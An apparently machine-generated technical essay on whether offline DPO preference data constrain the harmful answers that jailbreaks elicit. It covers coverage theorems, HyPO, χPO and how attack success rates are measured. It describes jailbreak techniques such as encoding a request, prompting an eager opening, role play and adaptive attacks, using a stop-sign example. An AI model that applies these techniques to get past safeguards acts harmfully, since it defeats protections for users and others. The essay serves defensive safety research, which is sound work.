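# Can offline preference data cover the harmful outputs that jailbreaks reach?

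## What would it mean for preference data to cover harmful outputs?

A large language model is first trained to predict text from a huge, varied body of documents, which leaves it able to answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones. Developers then train it further to answer helpfully and decline dangerous requests, commonly through preference training. The developer takes a prompt with two answers, labels the preferred answer "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjusts the model toward the chosen one. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Preference data are finite and attackers can write any prompt they like, so a model's safety depends on how well its training generalizes to prompts and answers outside the data.

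*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example in which someone asks which tools they need to cut down a stop sign. A model can refuse to help with vandalism or give a harmful answer that lists suitable tools. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced in April 2023, refused when the question was in ordinary English. It complied when the researchers sent the same question in a standard computer encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, which changed how the prompt looked but not the request or the harm.

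### How DPO uses a pair

The plain question, the refusal and the list of tools make up one preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains a model on such pairs directly. Call the question $x$, the refusal $y_w$ (the winner) and the list of tools $y_l$ (the loser). For this one pair the loss, which is the number that training drives down, is

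$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad\text{where}\quad m(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The quantity $m(y)$ measures how far training has moved the probability of answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough to make the loss low, so the model stays near its reference. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

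Before training, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the tool list, the loss falls to about 0.626. It falls by the same amount if the refusal's probability stays the same and the tool list's drops to a quarter of its original value. The loss depends on the difference between the two changes in log probability, so a change in either answer's probability can lower it.

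Each training step tries to make the refusal more probable and the tool list less probable. Both answers run through the same network, so these two changes interfere. The objective is only to widen the gap between the answers, so the refusal can become less probable as long as the tool list falls further. The step is largest when the model ranks the tool list above the refusal. Rafailov and colleagues measure this ranking with an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which replaces the separate scoring network used in older methods.

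Those older methods explain where the formula comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons and then train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset and the model's answers to them. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference. The ideal solution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But if we solve this expression for the reward and assume that people's preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards (the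 Bradley–Terry model), the two copies of $Z(x)$ cancel, leaving the DPO loss.

So DPO and RLHF aim at the same ideal model, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that DPO finds the optimum given the data in the dataset. In the RLHF objective, the answers $y$ come from the model itself, so a harmful answer that the model writes during training can receive a low reward. The DPO loss uses only answers already stored in the dataset. A third answer to the stop-sign question, such as a short story whose hero cuts down the sign with a named tool, would therefore have no term in the loss. Its probability would still change, because one network computes the probabilities of all answers and they must add up to one, but no label indicates whether it should rise or fall.

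Offline training uses a fixed set of prompts and answers collected beforehand. Online training samples new answers, and sometimes new prompts, as the model changes. An answer is on-policy if the current version of the model produced it, and off-policy otherwise. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both answers and people then rank them, so the pair is on-policy at the first step of training and less so at each later step. Many developers instead reuse public datasets whose answers came from another model. Rafailov and colleagues then suggest fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, to reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference model.

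### Coverage of prompts, answers and beginnings

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses "coverage" to mean how well a data distribution covers the outputs a model of interest may produce. This single term is too coarse for jailbreaks, because an attacker can go outside what the data covers in the prompt, in the answer, or partway through the answer.

Prompt coverage is how well the training prompts represent the prompts an attacker will use. A dataset with a thousand plain wordings of the stop-sign question covers plain wordings well but doesn't cover the encoded version.

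Answer coverage is the extent to which the training answers to a prompt represent what the model could say in response. If a developer adds the encoded question to the dataset with the same refusal and the same list of tools, the data now includes that encoding. It still lacks the short story, as well as a reply that opens with a warning about the law and then names the tools anyway. If the developer instead samples a hundred varied answers to the plain question and has people rank them all, the dataset has many answers but only one plain prompt.

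Prefix coverage concerns partly written answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on what it has written so far. If every chosen answer in the data refuses from its opening words, the data contain no example of a good continuation after a cheerful agreement to help. The rejected answer may well begin with such an agreement, but it carries on into the harmful part, so the data never show an answer that starts to comply and then stops. Wei and colleagues tested a family of attacks that ask the model to open its reply in an eager tone. On 32 harmful prompts, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in 22% of cases, compared with 6% when the requested opening was a neutral greeting. They suggest that once an answer has begun, pretraining strongly favours continuing it over abruptly reversing.

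### Mismatched generalization

The concern about coverage predates the debate over DPO. Wei and colleagues called the problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses more, and more varied, text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that safety training never covered. The encoded stop-sign question fits this account, because the model had learned to read the encoding and follow instructions written in it, but had probably never been trained on an example of refusing such an instruction.

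A comparison between models supports the idea. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of the two OpenAI models in the study, mostly failed to understand encoded requests, and an attack that used the encoding got a harmful answer for 3% of the 32 prompts. The same attack succeeded on 34% with GPT-4 because it could read the encoding. Claude v1.3's training blocked one kind of disguise but left others open. Every role-play attack failed against it, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but a combination of simpler tricks succeeded on 84% of the prompts.

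Wei and colleagues had no access to these commercial models' training data, so they inferred what safety training had left out. They also describe a separate failure, competing objectives, in which the prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. The eager opening is an example of this second failure, and it isn't clear that more varied prompts would fix it.

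These models were also not trained with offline DPO. Wei and colleagues trace GPT-4's training to the RLHF objective of OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT, which uses answers sampled from the model during training. Mismatched generalization concerns prompts, so sampling new answers to the same prompts does not directly address it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning in particular and hypothesizes that disguises a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

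*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows a DPO-trained model complying with a harmful request disguised as a film plot. This is one hand-picked example, and the same appendix shows the DPO-trained Vicuna-7B answering an undisguised request for someone else's account login with instructions for resetting the password. Because the model also fails without a disguise, the film example is weak evidence that the disguise made a difference.

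### Two remedies that experiments tend to mix

A developer worried about coverage can refresh the answers, search for hostile prompts, do both, or do neither. These two separate choices give four kinds of training.

| | Prompts fixed | Prompts adversarially generated |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers fixed** | Ordinary DPO on stored pairs | Offline DPO on collected jailbreaks |
| **Answers freshly sampled** | Online reinforcement learning on fixed prompts | Attacker-defender training |

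In the stop-sign case, ordinary DPO trains on the plain question with two stored answers. Online reinforcement learning repeatedly uses the same plain question but samples new answers each time, so it may happen to sample the short story and penalize it. Offline DPO on collected jailbreaks trains on the encoded question, if someone collected it, again with two stored answers. In attacker-defender training, a second language model keeps generating new disguised versions of the question while the first learns to answer them safely.

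That last method differs from offline DPO on jailbreaks in two ways. Its answers are freshly generated, and its attacks change as the defender improves, whereas collected jailbreaks stay fixed. Comparing attacker-defender training with ordinary DPO therefore cannot show which difference caused the result. Separating the two requires comparisons within a single row or column of the table, and few published comparisons do this.

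### The two views under test

One view is that offline training constrains a model only near its training data and leaves other harmful answers unconstrained. Song and colleagues state this most precisely. They show that offline methods such as DPO keep the model close to the reference model only under the data distribution, and they prove that DPO can fail badly where coverage is incomplete. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) apply the view directly to jailbreaks, writing that a fixed preference dataset leaves the model open to attacks missing from the dataset. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports a milder finding in the same direction, that DPO's implicit reward generalizes consistently worse than a separately trained reward model, though its experiments concern general human preferences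 and not attacks.

Song and colleagues analyse training and testing on the same distribution of prompts, so their result concerns missing answers, while Paulus and colleagues' claim concerns missing prompts. Either claim could hold without the other. "Unconstrained" is also too strong as a general description, since Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO raises the probability of the best answer although no training pair contains it. It does so because that answer shares features with answers in the data. Coverage of jailbreaks then depends on whether refusals share features in this way across disguises, which experiments would have to test.

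The opposing view holds that broad safety comes from sampling and adversarial prompts, and it too conflates two claims. The case for sampling comes largely from work on ordinary helpfulness. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that online methods outperformed offline ones and attributed the gap to on-policy sampling. The case for adversarial prompts comes from the builders of attacker-defender systems, including Paulus and colleagues. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also makes this case, presenting its co-evolving attacker and defender as an advance on "reactive safety patching via RLHF". RLHF already samples its answers, but these researchers find that it lacks a stream of new attacks.

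### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly all the evidence on either side comes as an attack success rate (ASR). In its simplest form this is the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced a harmful answer. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Many papers allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any of them works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write that version as

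$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\,t\le K_i: J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

with $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ answers $y_{it}$ to each (the search may stop early, at $K_i$), and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful answer. Both $J$ and $K$ can move the result enormously.

How many outputs count as harmful depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and put them to three models. The attack success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. They also read the 50 final answers selected for one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran two judges on 12 million stored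 answers and found a success rate per answer of 0.044 under one and 0.003 under the stricter one. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over several turns of conversation, required three judges to agree and found the largest drops in success rate for attacks originally evaluated with lenient judges.

Using the same judge for every model does not fully solve this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the expected ASR equals the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true failure rate. Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, that model's ASR is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers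 and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, that model's ASR is 46%. A DPO-trained model and an online-trained one may well refuse in different styles, so the judge alone could produce a gap of this size between them.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each independent attempt at a request succeeds with probability 1%, then 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time. In the baseline run of Nguyen and colleagues, none of the 50 plain requests succeeded against Llama 2-7B. When they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request, at an ordinary level of randomness, the language-model judge counted half of the requests as successes. Some of the answers were incoherent, so the figure should be treated with caution. Still, it bears on answer coverage because a model can pass a test by refusing a plain question once, while harmful answers remain probable enough to appear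 when the question is repeated.

Finally, attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack is a prompt prepared in advance without access to the model under test, while an adaptive attack adjusts to that model's responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Paulus and colleagues report a smaller gap for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without their extra training. Fixed attack prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, succeeded 31.6% of the time, while three established adaptive methods reached between 45.0% and 61.6%. Part of that increase comes from extra tries, since an adaptive method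 goes through many prompts for each request. The most successful of the three also needed access to the model's weights.

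## What does the theory guarantee outside the data?

An attack success rate reflects only the failures that someone has found. A theorem could also rule out failures on answers that nobody has tried. But with DPO, problems arise even when there are only three possible answers.

### Two models with the same loss

Suppose a model can answer the plain stop-sign question in only three ways: the refusal, the list of tools, or the short story that names a tool. The reference model refuses half the time, gives the list half the time and never tells the story. Every preference pair compares the refusal with the list. After training, one model gives the three answers with probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0), in that order, and another with probabilities (0.08, 0.02, 0.9).

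Both models have the same DPO loss because the refusal is four times as probable as the list in each, and the formula uses only that ratio from the model. With $\beta=1$, a pair that prefers the refusal has a loss of $-\log\sigma(\log 4)=-\log 0.8$, or about 0.223, under either model. The second model nevertheless generates the story nine times out of ten. Collecting more comparisons of the refusal with the list wouldn't help, since each would have the same loss under both models.

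The two models do differ in their KL divergence from the reference, which is about 0.19 for the first and infinite for the second, because the second gives 90% of its probability to an answer that the reference never writes. RLHF penalizes this divergence and estimates it on answers that the current model has just written, so it would penalize a model that told the story. The DPO loss uses only the stored answers.

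### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues base their theorems on this difference. They treat a whole answer as a single choice, which leaves out the partly written answers that some attacks exploit. Prompts come from a fixed distribution $\rho$, and people compare answers written by the reference model. The score $J(\pi)$ of a model $\pi$ is the RLHF objective averaged over $\rho$, with the true human reward $r^*$ in place of a learned one. The true reward has a finite range, and $\pi^*$ is the model with the highest score.

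Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every model $\pi$ that training might return,

$$\max_{x,y:\,\rho(x)>0}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

No model under consideration may make any answer more than $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as probable as the reference does. This condition holds if the reference gives every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. It fails in the three-answer case, where the reference gives the story a probability of zero.

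Local coverage requires the same bound, with a constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$, but only for models whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. The bound has to hold for fewer models, so $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

The theorems also need an assumption about how much training has learned. For DPO, Song and colleagues assume that the implicit reward $\hat r$ is accurate on average over the data:

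$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]\le\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}$$

They argue that we can't expect supervised learning to do better than this. The familiar claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent requires the much stronger assumption that the implicit reward is right for every answer.

Proposition 4.1 is the negative result. If global coverage fails, some model meets the accuracy assumption and still has $J(\pi)=-\infty$. Theorem 4.1 is the positive counterpart. If global coverage holds, then

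$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{dpo}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}\big)$$

meaning that the DPO model falls short of the best one by at most a fixed multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}$. The proof first bounds the shortfall by the reward error on answers that $\pi^*$ and the DPO model would write. The data bound the error only on answers from the reference, and moving from one set of answers to the other can magnify it by a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}$.

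Theorem 4.2 covers RLHF. If no learned reward exceeds $R'$ in size, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage at that distance is then enough:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{rlhf}})\le O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}\big),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{kl}}=\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is the reward model's average squared error on the same kind of data. The two bounds have the same shape. RLHF gets the smaller constant because its penalty applies to the answers that the model actually gives.

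### How a small error makes room for the story

We can work through the proof of Proposition 4.1 with numbers. We keep the reference probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), set $\beta=1$ and let the best model's probabilities be (0.8, 0.2, 0). We can take the true rewards of the refusal and the list to be $\log 1.6\approx0.470$ and $\log 0.4\approx-0.916$, because multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these rewards gives 0.8 and 0.2.

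Suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both answers. The average squared error is 0.01, which looks like good learning. The refusal's probability becomes $0.8\,e^{-0.1}\approx0.724$ and the list's becomes $0.2\,e^{-0.1}\approx0.181$, for a total of 0.905. Probabilities must add up to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the story, the only other answer. Since the story has zero probability under the reference, the KL divergence is infinite and $J$ is minus infinity.

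The refusal is still exactly four times as probable as the list, so the DPO loss equals that of the best model. An error that is equal on both answers doesn't change a preference loss. The same construction, with an error of $\log 10\approx2.3$ on each covered answer, produces the model that tells the story 90% of the time. Song and colleagues could have allowed an error of any size, but they kept it small because earlier counterexamples had relied on arbitrarily large reward errors. Even a small error gives the story more probability when $\beta$ is low. The story's share is $1-e^{-0.1/\beta}$, which is 63% at $\beta=0.1$.

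The proposition shows that a bad model can satisfy the accuracy assumption, but it doesn't show that DPO training, which starts from the reference and moves in small steps, will produce one. The infinite loss is also unrelated to harm. The true reward is bounded, so the minus infinity comes entirely from the KL term. A model would score just as badly if one in a million of its answers were a politely reworded refusal that the reference never writes.

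The guarantee also depends on how the loss is defined. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) treat DPO's loss as infinite for any model that gives probability to an answer with zero probability under the reference model. This convention rules out such models by definition, but the sum over stored pairs contains no term that penalizes them.

### Real networks give every answer some probability

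A language model computes next-token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every answer has a nonzero reference probability and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is finite. Proposition 4.1 therefore doesn't strictly apply, but $C_{\text{glo}}$ can still be too large for Theorem 4.1 to be useful. For example, if an answer has 20 tokens and each had a 1% chance under the reference, the answer's probability was $10^{-40}$. A model that now always gives this answer needs a coverage constant of $10^{40}$. Theorem 4.1 would then give a useful guarantee only if $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}$ were smaller than $10^{-40}$, which no dataset achieves.

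An appendix by Song and colleagues gives a construction that needs no zero probabilities. They give one answer a reference probability of $1/n^4$ and let the implicit reward overrate it by $n$, while every other answer has the correct reward. The average squared error is then $1/n^2$. If $n=20$, $\beta=1$ and all the true rewards are equal, the reference gives the overrated answer once in 160,000 tries and the average squared error is 0.0025, yet the trained model gives that answer about 99.97% of the time. A model can therefore have a low average error on the data and still almost always give a bad answer that the data almost never contain.

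That construction needs the implicit reward to be wrong by 20. If a reward model's scores and the true rewards can't exceed 1 in size, the model can't make an error that large, which is why the assumption in Theorem 4.2 matters. Song and colleagues admit that their counterexample would also make RLHF fail if the learned reward for the story could grow without limit. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during online training. DPO has no separate reward to clip, and nothing in the method caps its implicit reward.

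### What sampling cannot add to the reward model

The online method in these theorems samples new answers but collects no new human judgments, so its reward model learns from the same offline pairs as DPO. When the model being trained writes a story, the reward model has to score it by extrapolating from refusals and lists.

A bounded reward can still extrapolate badly. Suppose a second, differently worded refusal replaces the list of tools, and the reference gives the two refusals 49.5% each and the story 1%. The true reward is 0 for each refusal and −0.5 for the story. The reward model scores the refusals correctly but gives the story +0.5. Its average squared error on the reference's answers is 0.01, the same as in the worked proof. With $\beta=0.1$, the ideal RLHF model outputs the story 60% of the time. With the true reward, it would do so about 0.007% of the time.

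Theorem 4.2 holds here but guarantees almost nothing. A model that always tells the story makes it 100 times as probable as before, and that model is within the permitted KL distance, so the local constant is 100. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{0.01}$ gives 10, far more than the whole range of true rewards. DPO would reach the same 60% if its implicit reward contained the same error. Online training would at least produce many stories that a person could find by reading the samples, but the procedure in the theorem doesn't have anyone read them.

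The theory does separate the two families, but only by their upper limits on error. RLHF's limit is never higher than DPO's and can be far lower. Where the local constant is enormous, neither limit rules out large errors.

### HyPO adds unlabelled samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the stored pairs and needs no reward model. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) minimizes the DPO loss and adds a penalty:

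$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

At each step the current model writes new answers to training prompts, and the algorithm uses them, unlabeled, only to estimate the KL term. In the opening example, this penalty would distinguish (0.8, 0.2, 0) from (0.08, 0.02, 0.9), which the DPO loss alone cannot do. If training keeps the KL divergence below $2R'/\beta$, the guarantee of Theorem 4.2 applies to HyPO under local coverage. In practice nobody knows $R'$, so developers have to choose $\lambda$ by trial.

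The experiments cover summarization and chat, and none measures safety. The researchers trained two sizes of the open model Pythia on a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, then had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
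| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduces KL divergence substantially at both model sizes, as expected from a method that penalizes it directly. The smaller model's win rate is less convincing, because the gap is about four points and each method has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. HyPO's win rates also remained below published results for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not explain everything that online training adds.

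In the chat experiment, the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the win rate corrected for answer length was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, the average was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also received a penalty on long answers in this experiment, so its advantage over DPO can't be attributed to the KL term alone. One pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and three with DPO.

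A KL penalty also poses a problem for safety, because it holds the model near its reference whether the reference behaves well or badly. If the reference already gives a harmful answer to some prompt, the penalty works against the change the developer wants.

### A stronger penalty without new samples

Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is the wrong penalty for both families. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in 220,000 to one in ten. The KL divergence is only about 0.9, because it takes the logarithm of the 22,000-fold increase, which is about 10, and weights it by the answer's new probability of one in ten. The chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} - 1)^2$ over the reference model's answers, is about 1,100.

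Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO and stays fully offline. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and clips the resulting difference between the two answers. To see the effect, let the probability of an answer rise a hundredfold. Under DPO, this corresponds to an increase of $4.6\beta$ in implicit reward. Under χPO it corresponds to $103.6\beta$. A learned reward of ordinary size can therefore justify only a modest increase. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal model under DPO may make an answer up to about 22,000 times as probable as the reference did. Under χPO the limit is about 11, up to a constant factor.

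Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. In terms of the stop sign, let them be a refusal, an excellent reply that explains how to report a badly placed sign, the story, and gibberish. With ten preference pairs, the reference gives them probabilities of 50%, 5%, 5% and 40%. There is about a 12% chance that neither the excellent reply nor the story appears in any pair. Suppose that this happens, and that only two reward functions are under consideration, one of which favours the excellent reply and the other the story. They fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Their formulas then give these probabilities at $\beta=0.1$:

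| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Excellent reply | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Story | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

The average true reward was 0.30 before training. It fell to 0.03 with DPO and rose to 0.36 with χPO, even though both methods learned the same wrong reward. A quarter of the answers are still stories, which would be a terrible result for a safety-trained model. RLHF with the KL penalty would match the DPO column because its ideal solution has the same formula. Sampling answers without judging them again doesn't correct the reward, which limits what we can conclude from the separation that Song and colleagues proved.

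The guarantee for χPO rests on a weaker kind of coverage. For any model $\pi$, define

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is the average of the ratio that global coverage requires to be bounded everywhere. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$ and with high probability, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen comparison model $\pi'$ by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi'}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. The multiple depends on the range of the rewards and on the number of models that training could return.

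Applied to refusals, this is the most encouraging result for offline training. If the comparison model always refuses, $\mathcal{C}^{\pi'}$ is 2 when the reference refuses half the time and 100 when it refuses 1% of the time. The data have to represent one acceptable way of answering, not every harmful one. It would then matter much less whether an attacker can think of a new kind of harmful answer, at least on prompts like those in training.

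The guarantee requires demanding conditions, however. The implicit rewards must be bounded, and the class of models must include the ideal one. Choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing $\mathcal{C}^{\pi'}$, which developers don't, and without that choice the bound grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi'}$ itself instead of its square root. People's preferences must also follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, no offline algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee.

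The χPO experiment again used summarization, with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. At a standard setting ($\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons with a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. After four passes, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With $\beta=0.005$ and one pass, χPO won 50.6% and DPO won only 14.7%. So χPO tolerates poorly chosen settings much better than DPO does, but these experiments don't test whether it also limits harmful answers.

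### New labels on new answers

Some online methods collect new judgments as the model changes, but Song and colleagues left those for later work. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version. In each round, the current model writes two answers to every sampled prompt, a judge labels them, and minimising the DPO loss on this new batch produces the next model. The original model remains the reference in every round.

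They attribute the advantage of on-policy data to coverage improving during training. The first batch moves the model somewhat closer to the target, so its answers become more like the target's and the next batch contains more useful comparisons. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Offline training draws every pair from the starting model, so its coverage never improves.

To prove this, Kim and colleagues describe each prompt and answer by a list of numbers, called features, and assume that

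$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi(x,y)$ contains the features (this $\phi$ is unrelated to the function in χPO), and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The coverage constant $C$ compares how widely the features vary under the target model with how widely they vary under the models that might generate the data. In the worst case, offline training needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to reduce the error in the weights to $\varepsilon$. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ now limits how far the target's weights may be from the starting model's.

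With $C=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leaving out constants, the offline method needs a million pairs and the on-policy method about 39,000, over about four rounds. On-policy sampling reduces the number of pairs needed for greater precision, but both methods need about $C$ pairs before they learn anything. Suppose the starting model tells the story once in a million answers. A first batch of 10,000 pairs then has about a 2% chance of containing it. On-policy sampling has no mechanism for seeking out such an answer, so it would have to learn about the story from answers that share its features.

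The analysis also assumes a judge whose labels follow the true preferences exactly. If the judge is biased, the model converges to the judge's preferences instead. Kim and colleagues also warn against replacing the reference model with the latest model after each round, as some methods do, because each round then reapplies the same learned reward. In the earlier case where a reward model overrated the story, one round raised the story's probability to 60%, and a second would raise it to 99.6%.

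They also describe a less demanding method, in which half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training. That distribution is chosen to supply the prompts and answers whose features reveal most about $\theta$. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on $C$. Coverage therefore depends on how the offline prompts and answers are chosen, and not only on whether training is offline or online. However, the developer has to know the features and work through every possible prompt in advance, and no developer can do either for jailbreaks.

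### Prompts that never occur in training

All of this concerns answers rather than prompts. Two models can behave identically on every prompt in the training distribution, yet one refuses the stop-sign question when an attacker encodes it and the other complies. If the encoded question has $\rho(x)=0$, every quantity in the theorems of Song and colleagues is the same for both models. The score $J$, the reward error and the KL divergence are all averaged over $\rho$, and both coverage conditions cover only prompts with $\rho(x)>0$. In their proof for HyPO, Song and colleagues note that the implicit reward is bounded under $\rho$ but not for every prompt. Online training on the same prompts has no advantage here.

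Huang and colleagues' guarantee is an average, even though they assume for convenience that $\rho(x)$ is never exactly zero, meaning that any string of text might turn up in training. A model whose expected reward falls 0.01 short of the comparison model's may lose a full point on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest. An average is useful to a developer whose users' prompts resemble the training data, but it doesn't rule out the rare, large failures that an attacker looks for.

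The guarantee for Kim and colleagues' linear model does extend beyond the training data, because the same weights apply to every prompt. If training recovers those weights to within $\varepsilon$, the log odds between any two answers are off by at most $2\varepsilon$, even on a prompt that training never used. But this assumes that one known list of features describes people's preferences on all prompts, plain or encoded. For a jailbreak, that means assuming most of what needs to be shown, which is that what a model learns from plain prompts also applies to encoded ones. Claude v1.3's refusal of the plain stop-sign question did not carry over to the encoded version.

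## What happens to answers that appear in no training pair?

More than one model can fit the same preference data, and the coverage theorems do not establish which one DPO training will produce. Training still changes the probability of an answer that appears in no pair, because the same weights determine the probabilities of all answers, and this change can be helpful or harmful.

### Three answers and two features

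Song and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. It uses the same kind of linear model as Kim and colleagues' analysis, with two features for each answer. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its features, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

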